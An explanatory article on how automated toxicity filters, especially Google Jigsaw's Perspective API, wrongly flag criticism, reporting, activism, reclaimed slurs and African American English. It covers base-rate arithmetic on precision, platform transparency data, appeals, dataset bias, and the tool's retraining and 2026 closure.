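# How automated toxicity filters wrongly remove criticism, reporting and activism

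## How toxicity filters work and how they err

A toxicity filter is software that scores text for insults, hate or threats, combined with the action a platform takes when the score is high. The software may be a list of forbidden words, a program trained on examples, or a large language model. Social networks run these filters on posts and comments, and news publishers run them on the discussions under their articles. The platform may remove high-scoring text, keep it out of other people's feeds, or send it to a person for review.

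Platforms use automated filters mainly because of the volume of content. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed about 23.8 million unpaid posts, comments and other items in the European Union, and automated systems made 19.3 million of those removals, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Spam made up nearly half the total. Filters also reduce the amount of this material that people must review. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, describe outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and face severe mental health problems. York and McSherry (2026), who are critical of automation, name relief for moderators as its primary benefit in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group.

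The same filters also flag people who are not abusing anybody, because critical speech (criticism of people or institutions, reporting on abuse, and activism) shares much of its vocabulary with abuse. For example, a reporter covering a racist campaign quotes its slogans, and a politician who publishes the threats she receives repeats their wording.

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its Perspective API uses this definition to score any text a publisher sends. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Calling a minister a lying clown may well be toxic, but it is not hate speech, so a toxicity filter will flag some political criticism that a hate speech rule would allow. Hartmann and colleagues single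 out two kinds of acceptable speech as easy to confuse with hate. Counter-speech answers or rebuts hateful or false speech, often by quoting it. Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the insulted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense.

### From posting to appeal

Users expect a post to appear within seconds, so the scoring has to be fast. The crudest method is a lexicon, a list of words or phrases that the platform treats as signs of abuse. The program flags any post that contains one of them. Anybody can inspect the list and see why the program flagged a post, but it flags a post containing a slur whether the post is an attack or a complaint about one.

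To train a classifier, people label thousands of comments as abusive or acceptable, and the program learns which words and combinations of words go with each label. It then gives every new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1. If most of the training comments that contain "gay" or "Muslim" are hostile, the word itself raises the score, even in a friendly or neutral sentence. A training set can also rely too heavily on a few writers. In one set of hate speech from Twitter that Hartmann and colleagues describe, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it may learn those people's habits of speech better than it learns to recognize sexism or racism.

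A platform can write its rule as an instruction and have a large language model apply it to a post. If the policy changes, the platform rewrites the instruction, whereas a classifier would need new training examples. The model can also consider the surrounding conversation if the platform supplies it.

Large platforms also run matching software, which compares new posts with a database of items that earlier decisions marked as violations and removes exact and near copies. If a reviewer wrongly adds a news photograph or cartoon to the database, the software removes every later copy, regardless of who posts it or why.

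*How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) describes scoring a post and acting on it as separate steps. One model predicts whether the post is, for example, hate speech, and another system decides whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. The second step depends on a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. A platform may set several, so that a very high score leads to removal and a middling one to human review. Meta orders its review queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers' decisions become training data, so the model learns their mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

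The share of removals made without a person varies by subject. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 923,388 items in the EU for hateful conduct, Meta's current name for its hate speech rule. Automation removed 453,083 of them, or 49%. For spam the share was over 99%. A wrongful removal for hate speech is therefore about as likely to have involved a human reviewer as not, and a complaint about "the algorithm" may actually concern a hurried reviewer or the rule the reviewer was following.

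A platform that removes a post may also penalize its author. Under Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), a removal may add a strike that stays on the account for a year. One strike brings a warning, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024). Two to six can block features such as posting in groups. Seven stop a Facebook user from posting for a day, eight for three days, nine for a week, and ten or more for thirty days. If the violations continue, Meta disables the account. These escalating penalties are hard on people who document abuse, because they post similar material week after week, and a filter that errs on one item will probably err on the next.

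Users can appeal when a post is removed. Meta's median time to decide a complaint in the EU was 0.9 hours, and if the appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and removes the strike. Users who lose may be able to turn to the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which reviews Meta's decisions independently. Users in the EU can also go to an outside dispute settlement body, though its decisions don't bind the platforms. One such body took 65 days on average, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which is too late for a post about a demonstration the next day.

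### Why most flags can be wrong

People often confuse two measures of a filter's errors. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the filter wrongly flags as abusive. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are abusive. Because abuse is rare, a filter can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision.

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 comments, of which 10,000 (1%) are abusive. If it catches 80% of the abusive comments and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, it flags 8,000 abusive comments, misses 2,000, and flags 19,800 acceptable ones. About 71% of its 27,800 flags are therefore wrong, so its precision is about 29%.

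The same filter classifies 97.8% of all comments correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99%.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common abuse is. *Technological Solutions to Online Toxicity* (Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt, 2024) cites a collection of 100,000 tweets, about 5% of which were toxic. At that rate, about 32% of the same filter's flags would be wrong, compared with only 2.4% in a test set with equal numbers of abusive and acceptable comments. Developers often balance their data in roughly this way for sound technical reasons, but the precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a live comment section.

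The 2% rate of wrong flags is also an average over very different kinds of comment. Suppose that 20,000 of the acceptable comments quote or report abuse in order to rebut it or complain about it, and that the filter wrongly flags 20% of these, or 4,000. The other 15,800 wrong flags fall on the remaining 970,000 acceptable comments, a rate of 1.6%. A comment that quotes or reports abuse is then about twelve times as likely to be wrongly flagged as other acceptable comments, even though the overall rate is still 2%.

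The obvious response is to raise the threshold so that the filter acts only on higher scores. Suppose the higher threshold catches 60% of abuse, wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable comments overall, and flags 12% of comments that quote or report abuse. These figures, like those above, are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Per 1,000,000 comments | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged | 8,000 | 6,000 |
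| Abusive comments missed | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 29% | 55% |
| Flagged among the 20,000 that quote or report abuse | 4,000 | 2,400 |

The higher threshold produces almost 15,000 fewer wrong flags, but it also leaves up 2,000 more abusive comments, which harm the people they target. In this example, people who quote or report abuse benefit less than other speakers because their comments contain the words that produce the highest scores. Their comments made up a fifth of the wrong flags before the change and nearly half after it. Whether real filters behave this way has to be measured, but there is reason to expect it, because no threshold can separate a quotation from the original insult if both score equally high.

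What the platform does with a flag matters as much as the threshold. Automatically removing all 27,800 flagged comments would take down 19,800 that people had every right to post, whereas sending them to reviewers who judge well would mostly take up the reviewers' time. EFF recommends the Santa Clara Principles, civil society guidelines under which companies should automate removal only where they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. High accuracy over all comments does not justify that confidence because, as the arithmetic above shows, most flags can still be wrong.

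### The argument from intent

Better training data would fix some of these errors. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue that others would remain, because most platform rules and legal definitions make abuse depend on a person's state of mind, usually the speaker's. Systems cannot reliably determine a state of mind from the speaker's words. The researchers conclude that these systems will remove some posts that aren't abusive and miss some that are, and that they need other kinds of information besides the text.

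When a housemate threatens to kill someone for leaving the dishes again, ToxicBERT, an openly available classifier, marks the sentence as toxic and threatening. A review of how researchers build these systems found that, of 42 datasets of abusive text, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to labellers, and 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Only three did both and also asked whom the abuse targeted. Of 168 papers on detection methods, 16 used information about the user, and just two used the platform's own rules. So most labellers judged sentences with little context, and the classifiers learned to do the same.

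Hate speech rules do not always depend on intent. Wang and colleagues quote TikTok's definition as an example of the role of intent, but it covers content that "intends to or does attack" a group, so an attack counts whatever its author meant. Their paper also acknowledges that some approaches to moderation judge observable harm and ignore intent. Instagram's rules, however, at the time of the study, allowed people to share hate speech to challenge it or raise awareness, provided they made their intent clear. Reporters and campaigners need this exception, which relies on the distinction between use and mention, that is, between saying something in one's own voice and quoting it.

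A second doubt is whether people judge intent any better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read minds either. But a human reader often knows the circumstances: who is speaking to whom, what came before, and what the account usually posts. Courts routinely infer intent from outward evidence, and the paper gives the example of a signature on a contract. For most abuse, such as a stranger's detailed threat, the words are probably enough evidence. The argument has force when an attacker and a critic use the same words and only the circumstances tell them apart.

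Newer software reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same statements with and without context, its classifications changed, while four older classifiers gave inconsistent answers and relied on individual words. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5 and use context much better. But they can use only the context the platform gives them, and even a strong model can't reliably interpret a six-word comment on its own. Providing more context raises privacy questions, and people who label text with more context may disagree more about what it means. One of the paper's proposals is to ask users about their purpose when they post. That would help honest critics, but harassers could lie about their purpose.

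### Four kinds of evidence

Claims that filters silence critics are based on tests, company data, collected cases and appeals. Each kind of evidence can be used to answer a different question, and much of the public argument goes wrong because people treat one kind as another.

Researchers can test a filter by running it on sentences that people have already labelled as abusive or acceptable and counting the mistakes. Because the set includes acceptable sentences, they can calculate a false positive rate, and they can change one word at a time to see what affects the score. This isolates causes better than any other kind of evidence. But a wrong score in a test doesn't always mean a platform would remove the post, because the platform may use another model, set a higher threshold, or send the post to a person who lets it through. The customer's threshold helps determine whether a post is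 removed, and Hartmann and colleagues, who tested commercial moderation services, recommend that the companies selling them give customers better guidance on setting it. The labels also depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as abuse, and a test set rarely has the same mix of speech as a live platform.

Meta estimates precision by sampling content it has acted on and having people label each item as violating or not (*Precision*, 2025). Global precision at the end of the first half of 2026 averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This is far better than the 29% in the worked example, but the two figures measure different things. The example counts flags, which a platform may never act on, while Meta's figure covers every kind of violation, including spam, which is plentiful and easier to recognise. Meta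 warns against applying the overall figure to a single category. It acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement, so it measures each separately (*False Positive Volume*, 2025). Precision could therefore be much lower than 91% for hate speech, or for posts in one language.

A low error rate can also mean a large number of wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on its two platforms that quarter. People had posted hundreds of billions of items. For every hundred billion items, a rate below 0.1% allows for up to a hundred million wrongful removals, though the true number may be much lower.

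A more basic limit is that Meta's labellers judge posts against Meta's own rules. If a rule forbids a word in nearly every context, removing a news report that contains it counts as a correct decision and raises the precision figure. The standards also change. SMEX, a digital rights group, objected to Meta's claim of fewer mistakes in early 2025, arguing that the company was looking for fewer violations and measuring them against looser standards. Company data can therefore show how consistently a platform applies its rules, and whether it does so better than last year, but not whether the rules leave room for critics. Meta's global figures also do not separate journalists or activists from other users.

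Campaign groups collect cases of wrongful removal. A journalist sends in a screenshot, the group checks the post and the removal notice, and sometimes the platform restores the post and apologises. A well-documented case proves that the error happened and shows what the post contained and what its author lost with it. But we can learn almost nothing from such cases about how often errors happen, because people who know of the group are more likely to report to it, correct removals aren't recorded, and nobody knows how many acceptable posts of the same kind stayed up. EFF writes that mistakes disproportionately affect journalists and activists. The collected cases make that plausible, but calculating a rate for journalists would require a count of all their posts and a comparison with other users. A small number of reports doesn't prove that errors are rare either, since there may have been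 few witnesses. York and McSherry cite a warning by Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes vanishes unnoticed, because software can remove a video before anyone has seen it.

Appeal outcomes come closest to an independent check on real decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest, overturned 52% of the removals it was able to examine between April 2025 and March 2026. For hate speech, it overturned 45% (35 of 77). These rates can't be generalized to all removals, because they cover only cases in which the user took the trouble to go to an outside body and the platform sent the material. Where a platform sent nothing, the centre usually decided for the user by default, and such defaults made up 72% of its decisions. The centre also reviewed 1,433 complaints about alleged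 hate speech that platforms had left up, and sided with the complainant in 70% of them. Over-removal (taking down acceptable speech) and under-removal (leaving up speech that breaks the rules) both clearly occur, but the centre's figures can't establish which is more common.

The success rate of appeals varies greatly depending on which appeals are counted. Across all platforms in the EU, users won 30% of the 165 million appeals they made to the platforms themselves, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). On Facebook in the first half of 2025, Meta received 197,216 complaints about hateful conduct removals and restored 22,804 items, about 12%, compared with 55% for nudity. The low rate for hateful conduct might mean that Meta makes those decisions more carefully, or it might equally mean that the second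 reviewer has no more context than the first and makes the same mistake.

A removal that nobody appeals may still be wrong. In a study of Reddit users that Bodaghi and colleagues cite, 37% did not understand why the site had removed their post, which makes it hard to argue against the removal. Meta publishes an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta calls this a rough indicator, since it never reverses some errors and some reversals do not correct an error. For unpaid content on Facebook alone, the rate was 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. Every EU language in Meta's list had a rate above 4.1%, so the combined figure must include a lot besides ordinary posts.

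## Perspective API: a toxicity score learned from labelled comments

Jigsaw launched the free Perspective API in 2017 and will close it on December 31, 2026. A publisher's software sends it a comment over the internet and gets back a toxicity score in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) also lists Reddit and the Spanish newspaper El País as users. Researchers have relied on it too, and as recently as May 2026, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score posts on X from the 2024 US presidential election.

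### From a comment to a score

Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, and its first training comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss and argue over articles. Some 5,000 online crowd workers rated about 160,000 of these comments for toxicity, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of the model, a neural network trained on 127,820 comments that raters had marked as toxic or not toxic. By 2022 Perspective covered 18 languages, and Jigsaw had trained it on 38 million records.

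Perspective returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and can also return separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Researchers mostly use the toxicity score and pick a threshold. Nogara and colleagues report that Jigsaw recommended a threshold of 0.7.

In a real discussion, a comment with a score of 0.7 can be much less than 70% likely to be toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in real discussions. Suppose 0.7 does mean a 70% chance in such an even mix, so that at this score there are 7 toxic comments for every 3 acceptable ones. In one of Jigsaw's own test sets, 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so acceptable comments were about 9.4 times as common as toxic ones. In that mix, there would be 7 toxic comments for every 28 acceptable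 ones at a score of 0.7, so only about 20% of the comments with that score would be toxic. Even at 0.9, only about half would be.

Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about the speaker, and it reads only the first 501 characters. If a reporter opens a long comment with a threat she received and then condemns it for four paragraphs, the threat may make up most of what Perspective scores.

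The published definition of a toxic comment requires both rude or unreasonable language and a likelihood of driving people away. According to the review, however, the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Critical speech may meet only one. "You cowards have blood on your hands" is rude, but regulars in a political forum probably wouldn't leave over it. A calm, detailed account of torture in a police station isn't rude, but a rater might expect it to drive readers away. Neither comment is toxic by the published definition, but a rater following the instructions could have marked both as toxic, and the model learned from the raters' labels.

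The review also questions whether toxicity drives people away. It cites a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. The same post can put off one reader and draw in another, so whether it is "likely to make people leave" depends partly on who reads it.

### How insults in the data become shortcuts

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw noticed that early versions of the classifier gave an unreasonably high score to "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to identity terms, words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". Wikipedia's talk pages contained little ordinary discussion of being gay to balance the insults. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

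We can estimate how much weight a simple classifier would give the word "gay". If 9.6% of comments are toxic, a set of 100,000 contains 9,600 toxic comments. "Gay" appears in 288 (3%) of these and in 500 comments overall. That means 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, six times the overall rate.

A simple classifier treats each word as separate evidence. It starts with the odds that any comment is toxic, 9,600 to 90,400 or about 0.106, and multiplies them by how much more common each word is in toxic comments than in acceptable ones. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of acceptable ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 12.8, to about 1.36. If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common in both groups, "gay" alone raises the estimated probability that the sentence is toxic from 9.6% to 58%. If the speaker adds that he is Muslim, the odds rise by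 another factor of 2.2 and the probability reaches 75%.

The first two columns of figures below come from Dixon and colleagues. The last two are calculated from those figures in the same way, and are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that are toxic | Multiplier on the odds |
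|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 12.8 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 8.7 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 5.9 |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 2.2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | 0.6 |

The word "heterosexual" lowers the odds of a toxic rating. Google's *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the same asymmetry, in which toxicity classifiers marked "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as not toxic.

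The neural network in Perspective was more sophisticated than this and could take account of the words around "gay". With enough harmless examples, it would have learned that "I am a gay man" is not toxic. But if nearly all the training examples containing the word are insults, the network can do well in training by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a five-word statement scored slightly higher because of its length. People who campaign against homophobia, or report on it, can hardly avoid the words in the top half of the table.

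The obvious fix is to add acceptable comments containing the word until it no longer helps predict whether a comment is toxic. In the example, adding 2,500 acceptable comments with "gay" would bring the total to 3,000, of which the 288 toxic ones would be 9.6%, and the multiplier would be 1. The Jigsaw team did something similar with sentences from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless (99.5% were in a check of 1,000). They added 4,620 of these sentences, balancing each identity term separately at each comment length.

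To test the repair, the researchers wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the blanks with identity terms from a list of 51. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They trained each version of the model ten times and compared the false positive rates for the different terms. The differences between terms were about 29% smaller in the repaired model than in the original. In a control model, trained with the same amount of random article text added, the differences were slightly larger than in the original. Overall, the repaired model separated toxic from acceptable comments as well as the original did.

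The repair worked only partly, and only for words that someone had thought to list. It does nothing for a comment flagged for quoting a slur. Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write, so the 29% is weak evidence of how many real comments the repair would have saved from removal.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased score from an unfair result. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a bias against the word "gay" makes it harder to talk about gay people there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication and use the score to decide which to read first, they reach comments containing "gay" sooner and may publish them ahead of other people's comments. The New York Times used a Jigsaw tool that assists human reviewers, so a high score there did not automatically remove a comment.

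### How researchers collected and labelled the examples

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets were abusive. A random sample would therefore contain very little abuse for a classifier to learn from, so researchers search for words or topics that tend to attract it. This finds more abuse, but it also fills the data with whatever subjects the search happens to hit.

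One widely used set of about 16,000 tweets contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, and the words most closely associated with abuse in it were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive, so more than nine in ten of the classifier's flags were wrong. In a different set, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and in a set from Facebook, common Arabic first names correlated with abuse. A classifier trained on such data would be more likely to wrongly flag a report on antisemitism or a post that mentions a man called Nahid.

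The football set is also the one in which a few accounts wrote most of the abuse. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues gives these figures slightly wrong, as one account for the sexist tweets and 90% for the racist ones.

They recommend testing a classifier on data from a source it wasn't trained on. They scored each classifier from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines precision with the share of abuse caught, averaged over abusive and acceptable posts. The classifier trained on the football set scored 80.5 on its own data and between 53 and 62 on five others. Jigsaw's data did fairly well on this test. Its Wikipedia data started from a random sample and added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. A classifier trained on an expanded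 version of those data fell only from 88.2 to 85.8 on a Twitter set that had also been sampled almost at random. It did much worse on the three sets that researchers had collected by topic or keyword. Jigsaw's data were therefore less distorted by the search for abuse than many academic sets, but they still had the identity-term problem.

Raters also introduce errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether the writer was using African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In both sets, raters were more likely to mark tweets in this dialect as offensive or abusive.

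Classifiers trained on the labels repeated the pattern. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. For the second, the corresponding rates of wrong "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%. Checking only overall accuracy would have missed the problem in the first classifier, which was more accurate on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). About three quarters of the tweets in its training set were labelled "offensive", so it could be right very often by using that label freely, even while mislabelling many of the inoffensive minority.

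Sap and colleagues then ran the two classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black authors were about 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive" as tweets by white authors. This method avoids guessing race from dialect, but it assumes, as the researchers state, that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

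Perspective also tended to rate African American English as more toxic. In the version that Sap and colleagues used, "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, though speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless. The effect was weaker across large samples of tweets than these examples suggest. In December 2018 the researchers scored 100,000 random tweets from each of two broad collections, and toxicity had a correlation of only about 0.05 with African American English or with the author being Black. The correlation was between 0.3 and 0.45 in the two labelled sets, which contain far more swearing and slurs than ordinary Twitter.

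Part of the error seems to come from what raters know about a tweet's author. The same team asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements for each tweet. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when raters knew the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they knew the likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Still, the words were the same in all three groups, so the labels depended on information that a classifier given only the text does not have.

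Nobody outside Jigsaw can tell how much of Perspective's bias came from the raters. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that Jigsaw never documented who the raters were, so outsiders can measure the differences in scores between dialects but can't trace them to the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### Drag queens, activists, German speakers and members of Congress

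LGBTQ people sometimes insult each other affectionately, which linguists call mock impoliteness, and this can help them cope with hostility from outside. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to compare the tweets of well-known drag queens with those of white supremacists, and a significant number of the drag queens scored as more toxic. They argue that software that overlooks the friendly function of such language can silence the people it should protect. Part of the result follows from what Jigsaw set out to measure. A white supremacist can argue for expelling a minority in civil sentences, which may make the text hateful without making it rude. The 2026 review reports that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge. Even a toxicity score with no errors would be a poor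 substitute for a hate speech rule, because it could flag friendly insults and miss politely worded hate.

The same ambiguity appears in *The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination*, an undated study of activists' tweets. The researchers collected about 25,000 tweets for each of four movements, including anti-racism and LGBTQ rights, using supportive hashtags, and treated a score above 0.7 as toxic. In the LGBTQ set, 6,429 of 25,000 tweets scored above 0.7, compared with 840 of 24,160 in the anti-racism set. The researchers read the 100 highest-scoring tweets in each set and found that between 42% and 74% supported the cause, depending on the movement. The word "vagina" appeared 55 times, 51 of them in tweets that scored above 0.7.

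These percentages aren't error rates, because the researchers recorded whether a tweet supported the movement, and a supportive tweet can still swear at its opponents. They put "fuck racism" in a grey zone. It is arguably rude by Jigsaw's definition, and a rater could label it toxic in good faith. An activist whose post disappears is affected in much the same way whether the software misread the post or applied a definition that counts anger as toxic, but better training data would help only in the first case.

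Perspective's errors also varied by language. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. To check whether translation might have lowered the scores by removing swear words, they also translated Italian tweets into English, and those scores hardly changed. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. They also found the effect in summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are usually neutral in tone.

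A median of 0.132 is still far below any threshold a platform would use, so most German tweets would have stayed up. The difference mattered for tweets with high scores. In a simulation with 10,000 of the vaccine tweets, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all the thresholds the researchers tried, the median increase was about 430%. They report that the gap between German and English was largest where the German score was highest, but some of that is expected, because a high German score leaves more room for the English score to be lower. The cause remains unknown. A handful of exact values accounted for more than 10% of all the German scores, which suggests a fault inside the model, but neither umlauts nor particular words explained it. The researchers collected the scores in 2022 and 2023, so the results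 describe Perspective as it was then.

Perspective could score a German's criticism of the government's vaccine policy too high, but in other languages it could score abuse too low. The 2026 review cites an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The evidence closest to political criticism comes from tweets by members of the US Congress. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for these tweets with the judgements of people who had coded them for political incivility. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. This could mean that the software caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right, or that it caught 80% of them and about 21% of its flags were right. In both cases, most of the flagged tweets would not have been uncivil.

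The result does not show that Perspective failed at its own task, because F1 tends to be low when the target is rare, and incivility is not the same as toxicity. The review describes this as researchers using the tool to measure something it wasn't built for. A publisher who used Perspective to keep a political discussion civil would make the same mistake, and could remove other people's comments as a result. The study also covers only politicians, who rarely write like ordinary commenters. The review found similar problems wherever meaning depends on context, including in counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

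### Jigsaw's record

Much of what critics know about Perspective comes from Jigsaw's own publications. The company found the identity-term bias in its model, described it in a paper, and then ran a public competition to reduce it. The competition used about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017, labelled for toxicity and for the identities they mentioned. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Jigsaw researchers, introduced measures of bias that don't depend on a threshold, since the choice of threshold can change the results drastically. Jigsaw also published model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it performs, including on texts that mention particular groups. It gave customers advice on thresholds, which the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues calls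 a level of transparency uncommon among commercial services.

Some of this work was for people whose jobs involve critical speech. Jigsaw's researchers studied what female journalists and activists need to document and report harassment, and built a prototype for them called Harassment Manager. Other researchers tested whether showing raters the previous comment would help. It changed how raters judged some comments but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't improve the classifiers. Perspective's lack of context was therefore partly a problem that Jigsaw had tried and failed to solve with the methods of the time.

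Perspective also outperformed academic hate speech models on realistic data in a 2025 comparison cited by the review, though its results were poor in absolute terms. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, trained a model that beat it on test data from Civil Comments. According to the review, the amount of criticism Perspective received doesn't show that it was worse than filters that outsiders can't inspect. A platform's in-house classifier may have the same biases without any papers documenting them.

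Jigsaw was open about the problems it knew of and the data it released, but this defence is limited because it did not disclose who the raters were or, more seriously, changes to the model.

### Silent retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't choose to stay on an old version, and there was no list of changes. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce every one.

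Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured how updating Perspective affected scores on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. When they rescored the collection with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models that a benchmark had ranked for toxicity, although none of the models had changed.

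A publisher's filter might therefore block a comment one year and pass it the next, even if no editor has changed the threshold. The drop may well have been an improvement if many of those 10,000 prompts were harmless, but the scores alone can't show whether they were. The changes in scoring also make the studies above hard to compare, because Jigsaw's own paper dates from 2017, the scores for African American English from 2018 and the German ones from 2022 and 2023. The problem described in Jigsaw's paper had largely gone from simple sentences by the time of the undated study of activists' tweets, which found that most of the phrases in an early critic's list, such as "I am a gay black woman", no longer got high scores.

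In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and is not helping customers move to another service. After December 31, nobody will be able to score a new sentence with Perspective or repeat an old test. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions to raters.

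The shortcuts Perspective learned will outlast it in other models. Detoxify, which the review calls the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Google and DeepMind have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from the data they train language models on. Because Perspective over-flagged African American English and writing by LGBTQ people, this filtering removed a larger share of these kinds of text, and a model trained on less of a community's language will perform worse on it. Developers then used Perspective to grade some of the same models for toxicity, so the test had the same biases as the filter.

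## An experiment on quoting abuse in order to rebut it

Someone who posts "Jews are born greedy" uses those words to state a belief. Someone who replies that "the charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" repeats the same four words but only mentions them, in order to reject the belief. Philosophers illustrate the distinction with sentences such as "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has seven letters", which mentions it. A writer mentions a phrase when the sentence is about the phrase itself, for example, about who said it or what is wrong with it.

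People who oppose abuse often have to quote it. If a reporter writes only that a speaker at a rally "made offensive remarks", readers can't judge the remarks for themselves. A campaigner who wants a football club to ban a chant has to say which chant, and a witness to harassment has to repeat what the harasser said. On social media, these writers often leave out the quotation marks they would use in print, so a filter has to infer from the rest of the sentence whether they are quoting.

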